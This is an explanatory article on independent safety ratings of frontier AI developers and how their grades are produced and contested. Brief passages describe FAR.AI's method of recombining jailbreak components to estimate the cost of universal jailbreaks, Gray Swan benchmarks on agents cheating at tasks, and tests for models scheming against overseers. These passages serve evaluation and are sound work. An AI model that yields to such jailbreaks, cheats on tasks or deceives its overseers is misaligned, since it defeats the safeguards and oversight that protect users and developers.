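# Independent safety ratings of AI developers and the pressures on those who rate them

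## What safety ratings of AI developers are and who publishes them

A safety rating of an AI developer is a published grade or score that compares its safety practices with those of other companies. Ratings consider how companies look for dangerous abilities in their systems, what they promise to do when they find them, how they guard against theft and misuse, and how much of this they disclose. Most ratings cover the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These usually include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba and the French company Mistral. Nonprofit organisations, university researchers and, for a while, one individual running a website have published such ratings since 2023.

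Independent ratings are much older than AI. John Moody began grading American railway bonds in 1909, and the credit rating agencies that followed grade the debt of companies and countries. Other raters crash cars into barriers, compare hospitals by their death rates, test washing machines, or score corporations on their treatment of workers and the environment. Each gives a short judgement on something readers could not examine alone. Many have come into conflict with the companies they judge, and AI raters are beginning to as well.

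### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can use an AI company's products and read what the company publishes, but neither reveals much about how the company handles risk. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a safety test, enough detail to judge whether its result would hold elsewhere, or any sign of whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed explanation of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon would itself help people build one. Developers also run some systems only inside the company, so the public cannot test them.

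AI developers have good reason to describe themselves well, since they compete for customers, investors and staff. Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure inside companies, where safety teams face demands to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a product can ship on time. Warnings may also serve a developer's interests. When AI companies warned in September 2026 that their own systems could endanger humanity, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what they had to gain.

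Suppose two developers both say they test their models thoroughly before release, but only one does, and customers cannot tell which. The careful company pays for testing and gets nothing in return, while the other makes the same claim for free. Economists call this problem adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues think the market for frontier AI is prone to it.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when they appear. These frameworks should help people compare developers, but companies write their own, mostly voluntarily, and no two are alike. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, lists differences in where companies set their risk thresholds, how often they test, how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold, and whether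 the strongest response they promise is to pause development or to delete the model. Someone who wanted to know which company had promised more would have to read a dozen long documents that use different terms.

A developer may also fail to keep a public commitment. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for the danger of losing control of its models. Outsiders could notice the missing documents because the commitment was public, but they could not tell whether OpenAI had skipped the assessments or done them without releasing them.

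Raters read the frameworks, test reports and policies that few customers or legislators have time for, and compare them on a common scale. They mostly can't see what the companies keep private unless the companies choose to share it.

### Ratings, evaluations, audits and certificates

The press and the companies often treat these four as interchangeable, which lets a company answer a bad result of one kind with a good result of another.

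An evaluation of an AI model measures some property of the model by testing it. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a recent example, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, sends each model harmful requests and harmless requests on the same subjects. The score combines the share of harmful requests the model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would rank first. The test currently covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's similarly named AI Safety Index, discussed below, grades companies. A model can refuse every harmful request in the Artificial Analysis test even if its developer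 has no plan for handling a dangerous future model.

In an audit, an outside party with access to non-public information examines a company and checks its findings against the company's claims or a standard. Frontier AI has few examples so far. The closest is probably METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. All four companies took part. According to the report, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, which implies that METR saw non-public information. METR called the exercise a pilot.

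A certificate is a formal statement that a company or product meets a particular standard. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it held one under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. This type of certificate confirms that a company has the required procedures for managing AI risk, but it does not rank the company against its competitors or establish whether a particular model is safe.

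Unlike an audit or a certificate, a rating does not require the company's consent. DeepSeek did not answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire in 2026 but still received a grade. In the credit business, a rating that the company neither requested nor paid for is called unsolicited. The main advantage of such ratings is that they cover companies unwilling to share information, which are often the ones the public most wants to know about. The drawback is that the rater has less evidence. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned corporate buyers that the institute's scores do not certify how safely any model behaves in use.

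Some people who produce ratings seem to agree that ratings are not enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that assessment from public information is valuable but insufficient, and its 48 co-authors include Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray of the rater SaferAI, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford's transparency index, and Robert Trager, who sits on the Future of Life Institute's grading panel. The paper cautions that not every co-author endorses every claim. Its lead author works at AVERI, an institute set up to promote audits of frontier AI, so he has a stake in the conclusion.

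### The raters

The first ratings appeared within days of each other. On 18 October 2023 a Stanford University team published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored ten companies on how much they disclosed about their models. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) reported that they disclosed too little. On 27 October, just before it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, the British government published 42 recommended practices for frontier AI companies, and six leading companies released their safety policies the same day at its request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the recommendations in a rapid review and found that the companies fell short of them.

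One of the reviewers, Zach Stein-Perlman, went on to build AI Lab Watch, a website that listed actions a careful AI company would take and scored companies on whether they took them. Stein-Perlman (2025) says the motive was a worry that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a post announcing a rebuilt version of the site, Stein-Perlman admitted to not feeling great about the scores but thought they were much better than nothing.

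The best-known rating today comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has campaigned for years for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI. FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition since 2024. In these ratings, an indicator is one item that the rater assesses, such as a company's whistleblower policy, and a domain is a group of indicators that receives one grade. FLI's domains range from present-day harms to "existential safety", which concerns plans for keeping control of systems much more capable than today's.

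SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, rates only the risk management that companies describe in their safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined what those documents commit each company to. Their criteria come from established risk management in other dangerous industries. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explained the scale of an earlier round to general readers. Companies scored zero for a principle their framework did not mention and 100 per cent for exemplary practice.

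The newest assessment comes from the University of California, Berkeley. According to eWeek, it compared four companies in April 2026 with a set of high-priority practices for general-purpose AI. The practices probably come from *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley guide that adapts general risk management standards to AI developers and marks certain steps as high priority. The assessors found that the companies followed the practices to varying degrees, and called for better documentation and stronger controls, including after a model's release.

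| Rating and publisher | What it rates | Evidence and scoring | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of 9 companies, by 37 indicators in 6 domains | Public material and a company survey; 7 experts give letter grades, which FLI averages | July 2026 |
| SaferAI's ratings, Stelling and colleagues | Safety frameworks of 12 companies, by 65 criteria | Text of the published frameworks; weighted percentage scores | December 2025 |
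| AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman | Actions of 7 companies against extreme risks | Public information; percentage scores by category | 2025; no updates since September of that year |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford CRFM | Disclosure by 13 companies, by 100 indicators | Reports from the companies or compiled by the researchers; points out of 100 | December 2025 |
| Berkeley risk-management assessment, as described by eWeek | Risk management at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta | Comparison with high-priority practices for general-purpose AI; degree of alignment | April 2026 |

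These raters do not all measure the same thing, so averaging their scores would be a mistake. The Stanford index rates openness, so a company that gave a full and honest account of poor precautions could do well on it. SaferAI's scores depend on what a company's written framework contains, which may be more or less than the company does in practice. FLI's rating is the broadest, and so depends most on its reviewers' judgement.

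They also depend, to different degrees, on the companies' help. Five of the nine companies completed FLI's latest survey, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the ones that did not respond. Stanford's researchers invited companies to report on themselves. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven did, and the researchers had to write the reports for the other six. Those six included the four companies that later did not respond to FLI, as well as Anthropic, which answered FLI's survey and ranked first in its grades. Whether a company fills in a rater's forms is evidently a poor predictor of its score.

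Even university raters have to take care to stay independent. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that Kevin Klyman took a job at Google, one of the rated companies, in October 2025. They add that the scores were final by then and that Bommasani had independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

### Who reads them

Journalists are the most visible readers of these ratings. FLI names The New York Times, the Financial Times and Reuters among the outlets that covered its December 2025 edition, and Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) presented FLI's and SaferAI's findings side by side. Coverage tends to dwell on how low even the best grade is, a C+ for Anthropic in July 2026. Some of it is more careful. Axios mentioned FLI's long record of advocacy and the known worries of several panel members,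 and printed Mistral's objection that the grading penalises companies that release their models openly for others to modify.

Safety ratings have a looser connection to legislators. Stelling and colleagues observe that new laws increasingly use safety frameworks to hold companies accountable, so independent assessments of what those frameworks commit companies to would clearly help anyone drafting or enforcing such laws. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is a report on how the state should implement the law. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would go further, requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks.

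eWeek considers the FLI index useful to corporate customers for comparing how suppliers govern themselves, but much less useful for choosing a product. It advises purchasing departments to ask suppliers for test results, incident procedures and an explanation of any change to their safety commitments. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers already exclude harms from AI because they cannot put a price on them, and that they lack standardised, quantified data about risk. The FLI index does not provide such data, since its letter grades are averages of seven opinions.

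Investors have had a direct reason to follow safety ratings since November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market. *Anthropic, OpenAI Lead New AI Safety Index* (Jain, 2025) had already reported the grades to small investors on Stocktwits, a site for people who trade shares. A bad grade was mainly an embarrassment for a private company, but shareholders in a listed company can sell in response, which makes a safety rating a little more like a credit rating. It is too early to know whether any shareholders have sold because of a bad grade.

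The more such readers rely on a grade, the more a company gains by changing it. Raters need funding, and their funders may come to expect something in return. Companies hold the best evidence and can withhold it from a rater they dislike. A company with a bad grade can sue, and a small nonprofit may be unable to afford the case even if it wins. Governments displeased by a rater's findings can demand its files or make its work harder in less visible ways.

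## How a grade is produced

Companies, donors and governments may all want a different grade, and how easily anyone can influence it depends on how the rater produces it. FLI's AI Safety Index is the best place to start because FLI publishes the evidence its reviewers read (about 85 pages in the July 2026 edition) and the rules for turning their opinions into a letter grade.

### FLI's index, step by step

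The Future of Life Institute first decides what to look at. Thirty-five of the 37 indicators in the July 2026 edition, which it calls Summer 2026, come from the December 2025 edition. The two new ones cover how a company responds to serious safety incidents and how it governs military use of its AI. The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): whether the company tests its main models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders can test them before release.
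- Current harms (9): results on public safety benchmarks, user privacy, watermarking of AI output, and the two new indicators, among others.
- Safety frameworks (4): how well the company's published framework covers the identification, analysis, treatment and governance of risk.
- Existential safety (4): the company's strategy, its monitoring of the models it uses internally, its own safety research and its support for outside researchers.
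- Governance and accountability (4): one indicator on the company's legal structure and three on whistleblowing.
- Information sharing (10): a wide range, from publishing the standing instructions a developer gives its model to the company's stance on AI legislation.

FLI next chose the companies to grade, using the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models, as it stood on 11 April 2026. It also considered which companies were still investing in new frontier models, and it required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but FLI kept it for one more edition. Mistral is new since December.

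FLI's staff then gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it is public: company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. The rest comes from the 35-question company survey. The staff sorted the evidence into one grading sheet for each domain, with the facts about every company listed under each indicator. The sheets also summarise the relevant Chinese, European and American state rules, which FLI offers reviewers as background and does not use to set grades.

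Seven reviewers, all volunteers, received the sheets on 3 June. Five are professors who work on AI, one directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, and one runs Encode, a youth advocacy group. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. The sheets described each grade in absolute terms, so reviewers were not supposed to grade on a curve. FLI set no weights for the indicators within a domain and left each reviewer to decide what mattered most.

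The Future of Life Institute (FLI) converted the reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the scale American universities use, from 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A and 3.7 for an A- down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It averaged the grades in each domain, averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score, and converted that back to a letter. The last column gives the distance from each score to the nearest grade boundary. The December scores come from FLI's previous edition.

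| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Nearest change of letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | 0.04 short of B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | 0.02 short of C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | 0.01 above the bottom of C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | 0.02 above the bottom of D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | 0.12 short of D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | 0.13 short of D |
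| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | 0.05 short of D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | 0.23 short of D- |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | F | 0.37 short of D- |

Five of the nine companies are within 0.05 of a different letter grade, so many of the individual grades do not look reliable. The broad groups look fairly reliable, since Google DeepMind in third place is 0.69 ahead of Meta in fourth.

### Where error gets into the index

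The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cannot verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It leaves out some important practices, such as how much a company spends on protecting its model weights (the files that contain a trained model), because companies rarely disclose them. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On governance, some found little to assess at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

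FLI weights its six domains equally but sets no weights within them, and some domains have more indicators than others. If a reviewer treats every indicator in a domain as equally important, the three whistleblowing indicators make up three quarters of their domain and an eighth of the overall grade. Military use is one of nine indicators in its domain and makes up less than 2 per cent of the overall grade. FLI probably didn't intend whistleblowing to count more than six times as much as military use.

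Leaving the weights to reviewers also makes a grade hard to interpret. Between December and July, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-. Over the same period, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its models approached certain danger thresholds, and one reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also praised the framework as the most detailed of the nine. They may have given the detail more weight than the dropped promise, but FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check. The confidentiality also conceals how far the reviewers disagreed, since a domain grade of C could mean that everyone gave a C or that some gave an A and others an F.

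### Recomputing Anthropic's score

Anthropic's six published domain grades are C+ for risk assessment, B- for current harms, B- for safety frameworks, D+ for existential safety, B for governance and B+ for information sharing. On FLI's scale, their average is

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave Anthropic an overall score of 2.66, which is 0.11 higher than the average of Anthropic's domain letter grades. The difference almost certainly comes from rounding. FLI appears to round scores down to a letter, since Anthropic got a C+ (2.3) even though 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7). All 24 overall scores in the last three editions fit this rule, including the seven from July 2025. If FLI treats domain scores the same way, a domain grade of C+ can stand for anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7. Averaging the letters then leaves out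 whatever each domain scored above its letter's minimum, which for Anthropic averaged 0.11 per domain.

The other eight companies' scores support this explanation. The average of each company's letter grades is 0.06 to 0.31 below its published score. If FLI rounded to the nearest letter, some of these averages would probably be above the published scores.

The six letters don't determine the overall grade. Anthropic's letters fit any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90, which could be either a C+ or a B-. The range of possible scores is wider at the bottom of the table, because an F covers everything from 0 to 0.7, about twice the width of the other grades. Alibaba Cloud, for example, has slightly better letters than Z.ai but a slightly lower score, 0.87 against 0.88.

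The choice of domains also affects the grade. Without existential safety, Anthropic's other five letters average 2.80, a B-, and because of rounding its true average would be at least that high. FLI says it includes existential safety because the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it and planning for it has become a pressing need. Anthropic's C+ therefore reflects FLI's view of what safety includes as well as the company's conduct.

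### How OpenAI lost its plus

OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026, and FLI's scorecard marks the change with a downward arrow. The underlying score fell by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28, which took it below the 2.30 cutoff for a C+.

OpenAI would have kept its C+ if three of its grades had been one step higher, and perhaps if only two had been. If all seven reviewers had graded it in all six domains, there would have been 42 grades, and raising one of them by a step, say from C to C+, would have added 0.3 to the total and about 0.007 to the average. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so there were fewer grades and each one affected the average more.

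A fall that small could easily have come from changes in the assessment rather than at OpenAI. One reviewer, Robert Trager, was new to the panel, and the current harms domain had two more indicators than before. But OpenAI's letter fell in three domains (risk assessment, governance and information sharing) and rose in two (current harms and existential safety). In risk assessment it dropped two steps, from B to C+. The reviewers' comments suggest some reasons, including OpenAI's disclosure that some external testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The domain results are a better guide to what changed at OpenAI than the overall letter.

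OpenAI scored 2.10 in July 2025, which was also a C. Its letter grade then rose and fell back to C, but it kept most of its gain in score, ending at 2.28. One paragraph of FLI's report mistakenly gives OpenAI a C+ beside that score, while the report's tables and Axios give it a C.

FLI could avoid most of this by leading with the scores and reporting how much the reviewers disagreed. It does publish the scores, but less prominently, so a reader may remember that OpenAI was downgraded without knowing that the downgrade rests on about 0.03 of a point.

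### SaferAI's percentages

SaferAI gives its reviewers far less freedom. It rates only companies' published safety frameworks, so research papers and model cards (the documents that accompany a new model) do not count. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out the 65 criteria, one of which is whether the company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept.

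Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three parts of every framework, another scored the part on governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. SaferAI published a score, the reasons for it and suggested improvements for each of the 780 judgements, which covered 65 criteria at twelve companies. Outsiders can therefore dispute a specific judgement, which they cannot do with an individual FLI reviewer's grade.

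SaferAI fixes its weights in advance. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a grading sheet from an earlier FLI edition, reproduces some of them along with SaferAI's scores at the time. In one group of two criteria, Anthropic got 50 per cent for covering the risks known from the literature and 10 per cent for explaining which risks it had left out. The two count equally, so Anthropic scored 30 per cent for the group. The group makes up 40 per cent of risk identification, which makes up a quarter of the total, so each criterion is worth 5 per cent of a company's overall score.

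A different score on one criterion can change a ranking. In SaferAI's paper, Meta scores 21 per cent overall and Google DeepMind 20. Raising DeepMind from 25 to 50 per cent on a criterion worth 5 per cent of the total would add 1.25 points and could close the gap. On the paper's scale, 25 per cent means "partially addressed" and 50 means "moderately addressed", and Stelling and colleagues admit that the line between the two is not always sharp.

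Overall scores in the paper run from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 and a median of 18. The scores are low, but the benchmark is deliberately ambitious. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 51 per cent.

The gap between a company's framework and its conduct is a larger source of error. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company can also score well for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), another of the older grading sheets, gave xAI 40 per cent on decision-making and Google DeepMind 13, largely because xAI's written framework named people responsible for each risk and set out how to escalate an incident.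 A year later an FLI reviewer faulted xAI for having no defined decision-making authority, although xAI had revised its framework in the meantime.

Companies complain about the narrow evidence. When SaferAI published an earlier round in July 2025, Google DeepMind objected that it had not counted all of the company's safety work, Semafor reported. Meta had just overtaken DeepMind, which had scored twice as much as Meta the previous October. Some of that reversal may be due to SaferAI, which considered all public documents in its first round and later only frameworks. The change was sensible, since large companies publish more and would otherwise have an advantage, but it makes the two rounds hard to compare. A reader who saw only the rankings would have credited Meta with all of the improvement.

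SaferAI also has a disclosed connection to one of the companies. It helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24 per cent. Publishing the reasons for each score gives some protection against bias, because anyone can compare G42's framework with its marks.

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026 and says it keeps its method fixed so that scores stay comparable. Ratings based on documents need updating because developers revise those documents. The paper, for instance, scores Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with a version that weakened its pause commitment.

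Agreement between SaferAI's and FLI's reports, which Semafor noted in July 2025, is weaker evidence than it seems because FLI's safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators. For the July 2026 edition, SaferAI also supplied the underlying evidence, although FLI's own reviewers did the grading. If SaferAI misses something in a framework, FLI's reviewers may well miss it too.

### AI Lab Watch's weighted actions

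Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch weighted each action on its list. It counted having a good framework, but also publishing safety research and other conduct that SaferAI ignores.

Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, while their own ratings put Meta slightly ahead. They think the two assessments complement each other, because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, while DeepMind has a stronger record of research and model cards. That seems right to me for these two companies, but it also means we can't say which is safer until we decide what to count.

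One person chose the actions, set the weights and judged the evidence, so a single misjudgement could affect every company's score. The site is also out of date, so FLI, which uses its list of the companies' safety research, had to add everything published since the last update.

### Testing the models instead

Some raters test the companies' products instead of reading their documents. FLI does a little of this indirectly, using results from public safety benchmarks for four of its indicators. Its reviewers were not very impressed by these results and described passing as a matter of "basic functionality".

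FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published a security ranking of four leading AI models on 29 July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains how it measured the cost of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, built software that recombined them into a vast range of new attacks, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models under identical conditions. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons. The score is an estimate of what an attacker using the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

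Two of the models resisted every attack, while the other two were broken at low cost, and the estimated attack costs differed by more than a hundredfold. One reviewer's subjective judgment is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and FAR.AI's scoring depends less on opinion than FLI's or SaferAI's.

People still make the important choices. FAR.AI decides which attacks to include and set the threshold at three-quarters. It says that its estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. It also held some attacks back from the test. A model that withstands the test has therefore resisted only the attacks FAR.AI tried, and FAR.AI says that this does not certify the model as secure.

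The other recent example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company. Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks, runs new models on them and publishes the results. The tracker had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports by late 2026. One benchmark measures how often a single attack gets a model to help with chemical weapons. Another measures how often an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, cheats to finish an ordinary job. Some of the attacks come from public competitions in which people try to get past the models' safeguards.

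This is probably the tracker that Whitehead (2026) described on 2 December in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Whitehead reported that models differ widely in how they behave as agents and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, did worst.

Gray Swan can work much faster than a panel. Its newest reports cover models released in the middle of November, while FLI's current grades use evidence from before 3 June. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good. It has chemical misuse results for 54 models but cheating results for only 20, so a model's absence from a list is not evidence of how it would do.

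## Whether the grades measure safety

Gray Swan and FAR.AI can run a test again if someone doubts the result. FLI and SaferAI grade conduct that mostly happens out of public view, so their critics have more to dispute. These critics question whether the grades measure safety or only what companies publish (validity), and whether other experts would have given the same grades (reliability). Some also doubt that the graders were neutral.

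### Safety or disclosure

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) concedes that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just says little about good ones. By FLI's definitions, 18 of its 37 indicators reward something a company has published, signed or stated in public, including all ten on information sharing and all four on safety frameworks. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally within each domain, those 18 would make up just under half of the overall grade.

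In July 2026 the five companies that answered FLI's survey ranked above the four that didn't, though Z.ai, which answered, beat Alibaba Cloud, which did not, by only a hundredth of a point. Two explanations fit the published grades. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, and answering may also raise a grade, because the answers fill gaps in the evidence and FLI counts a completed survey as one of its indicators.

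One rough check on how much openness affects the grades is to leave out the information-sharing domain. The remaining five letter grades average 2.40 for Anthropic, 1.98 for OpenAI, 1.80 for Google DeepMind and 1.00 for Meta. Each average is slightly lower than the company's average over all six domains, and the four companies stay in the same order. So openness seems to add a little to the leaders' scores without accounting for their lead. The check is weak because the other five domains also rely heavily on published evidence.

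Some ways of earning a better grade have little to do with safety. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) listed steps companies could take to raise their scores with "relatively modest effort", and the first one for Anthropic was to publish its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing a policy is useful because it exposes the policy to criticism, but it gives employees no new protection.

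FLI's reviewers look beyond the documents when they have other evidence. FLI considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. Reviewers can only do this when a journalist or an employee has already revealed something, which probably happens more often at large American companies than at Chinese ones.

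SaferAI defends its reliance on documents more directly. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate a company that does more than it writes down, and overrate one that promises a lot and does little. They argue that companies should document their practices publicly, because nobody can hold a company to a commitment it has not made. They also ignored research papers because outsiders can't tell from a paper whether a company still does what it describes. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of risks. If its current framework does not mention the practice, Anthropic may still do it, or may have tried it once and stopped.

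In July 2025, Google DeepMind objected that the FLI and SaferAI ratings overlooked some of its safety work. According to TIME, SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google did good safety research but made few solid commitments, and that it had released its Gemini 2.5 model without sharing safety information. These positions are compatible because research can make a company's models safer without committing it to anything, and SaferAI scores only the commitments.

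The meaning of a low score depends on why a company stays silent. A company with good practices usually gains by describing them, so silence is some evidence of weakness. But a careful company may have reasons to write less. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which gives the developer's lawyers a motive to keep the wording vague. Stelling and colleagues answer that this legal exposure is the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. Even so, a low SaferAI score is good evidence that a company has promised little, but weaker evidence that its safety practices are lacking.

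Companies can also edit the documents. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and the final framework, released in August, omitted those thresholds. SaferAI's researchers noticed the change only because xAI had published the draft.

### Nothing to check the grades against

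Investors can check credit ratings because some borrowers default. Suppose an agency gives 1,000 bonds a grade that usually means a 2 per cent chance of default within five years. About 20 of them should default, and if 60 do, the agency was too generous. It can then correct its method, and investors can compare its record with its competitors' records.

Safety ratings are more like ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct, than like credit ratings. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, point out that creditworthiness is fairly clearly defined as the probability of default, while ESG performance depends on values that differ between people and change over time. Credit agencies also work from financial reports whose standards have converged over a century, while ESG raters work from reports that companies write largely as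 they like. Berg and colleagues think these differences explain why credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 99 per cent, far more closely than ESG ratings do. That figure is approximate, and they calculated it by converting credit grades from a 1998 study into whole numbers, as they explain in the working version of the paper (Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon, 2020).

For catastrophic risk the difficulty is worse, because a useful rating has to separate companies whose risks are all small. If, for illustration, the least careful developer had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and the most careful had a 1 in 1,000 chance, a good rating should detect that tenfold difference. Yet after ten years there would still be about a 90 per cent chance that neither had caused a catastrophe, leaving them with the same record. It would take about 300 company-years without a catastrophe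 to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the risk was below 1 in 100 a year. Nine companies would need about 33 years to reach that total.

Stelling and colleagues note that aviation and similar industries learned from their accidents, but that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave no opportunity to learn. This is a good argument for rating precautions instead of outcomes, but without data on outcomes, nobody knows how much each precaution reduces risk. SaferAI sets its weights by its own judgement of importance, FLI's reviewers do the same privately, and neither can check those judgements against outcomes.

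Smaller harms are more common than catastrophes and could provide a partial check on the grades. FLI added an indicator on serious incidents in 2026, and its reviewers discussed lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides. Two companies they mentioned in that discussion, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are near the top of the index. Companies with more users will have more incidents and attract more lawsuits, so this doesn't show that the index ranks companies in the wrong order. A fair test would divide incidents by usage and compare grades with later incidents, because reviewers have already counted the earlier ones. Even that test would provide little evidence about rare catastrophes. FLI expects that its current harms domain understates real harm, and suggests treating benchmark results as a floor.

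Raters could also check whether companies keep the commitments that earned them points. In one discouraging early case, Anthropic, which had the highest score in SaferAI's paper, has since weakened its promise to pause. One case proves very little, but evidence about whether companies keep their commitments will accumulate much faster than evidence about catastrophes.

### How far reviewers agree

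FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so its reviewers' disagreements are publicly visible only in their comments. Two reviewers considered OpenAI's risk assessment the broadest, while another praised Anthropic's tests for autonomous research and for scheming, in which a model deceives the people overseeing it. One reviewer argued that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". A reviewer who holds that view would presumably grade Anthropic's plans lower than one who doesn't.

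FLI acknowledges that panelists' backgrounds shape their judgements and that letting experts use discretion makes them less consistent. It could measure their consistency by calculating Krippendorff's alpha from the confidential grades. Alpha is a standard measure of agreement that is 1 when graders agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Berg and colleagues cite the usual rule that values above 0.8 are desirable and that 0.667 is the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Publishing only the panel's alpha would not identify anyone, so it would preserve the confidentiality that may help reviewers grade powerful companies frankly.

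SaferAI publishes the reasons for its scores but no measure of how much its raters agreed. Its researchers discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, so the results do not show how much two people scoring alone would have differed. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues handled this well in 2023 by putting their whole scoring spreadsheet online, so that readers could enter different scores and see how each company's total changed.

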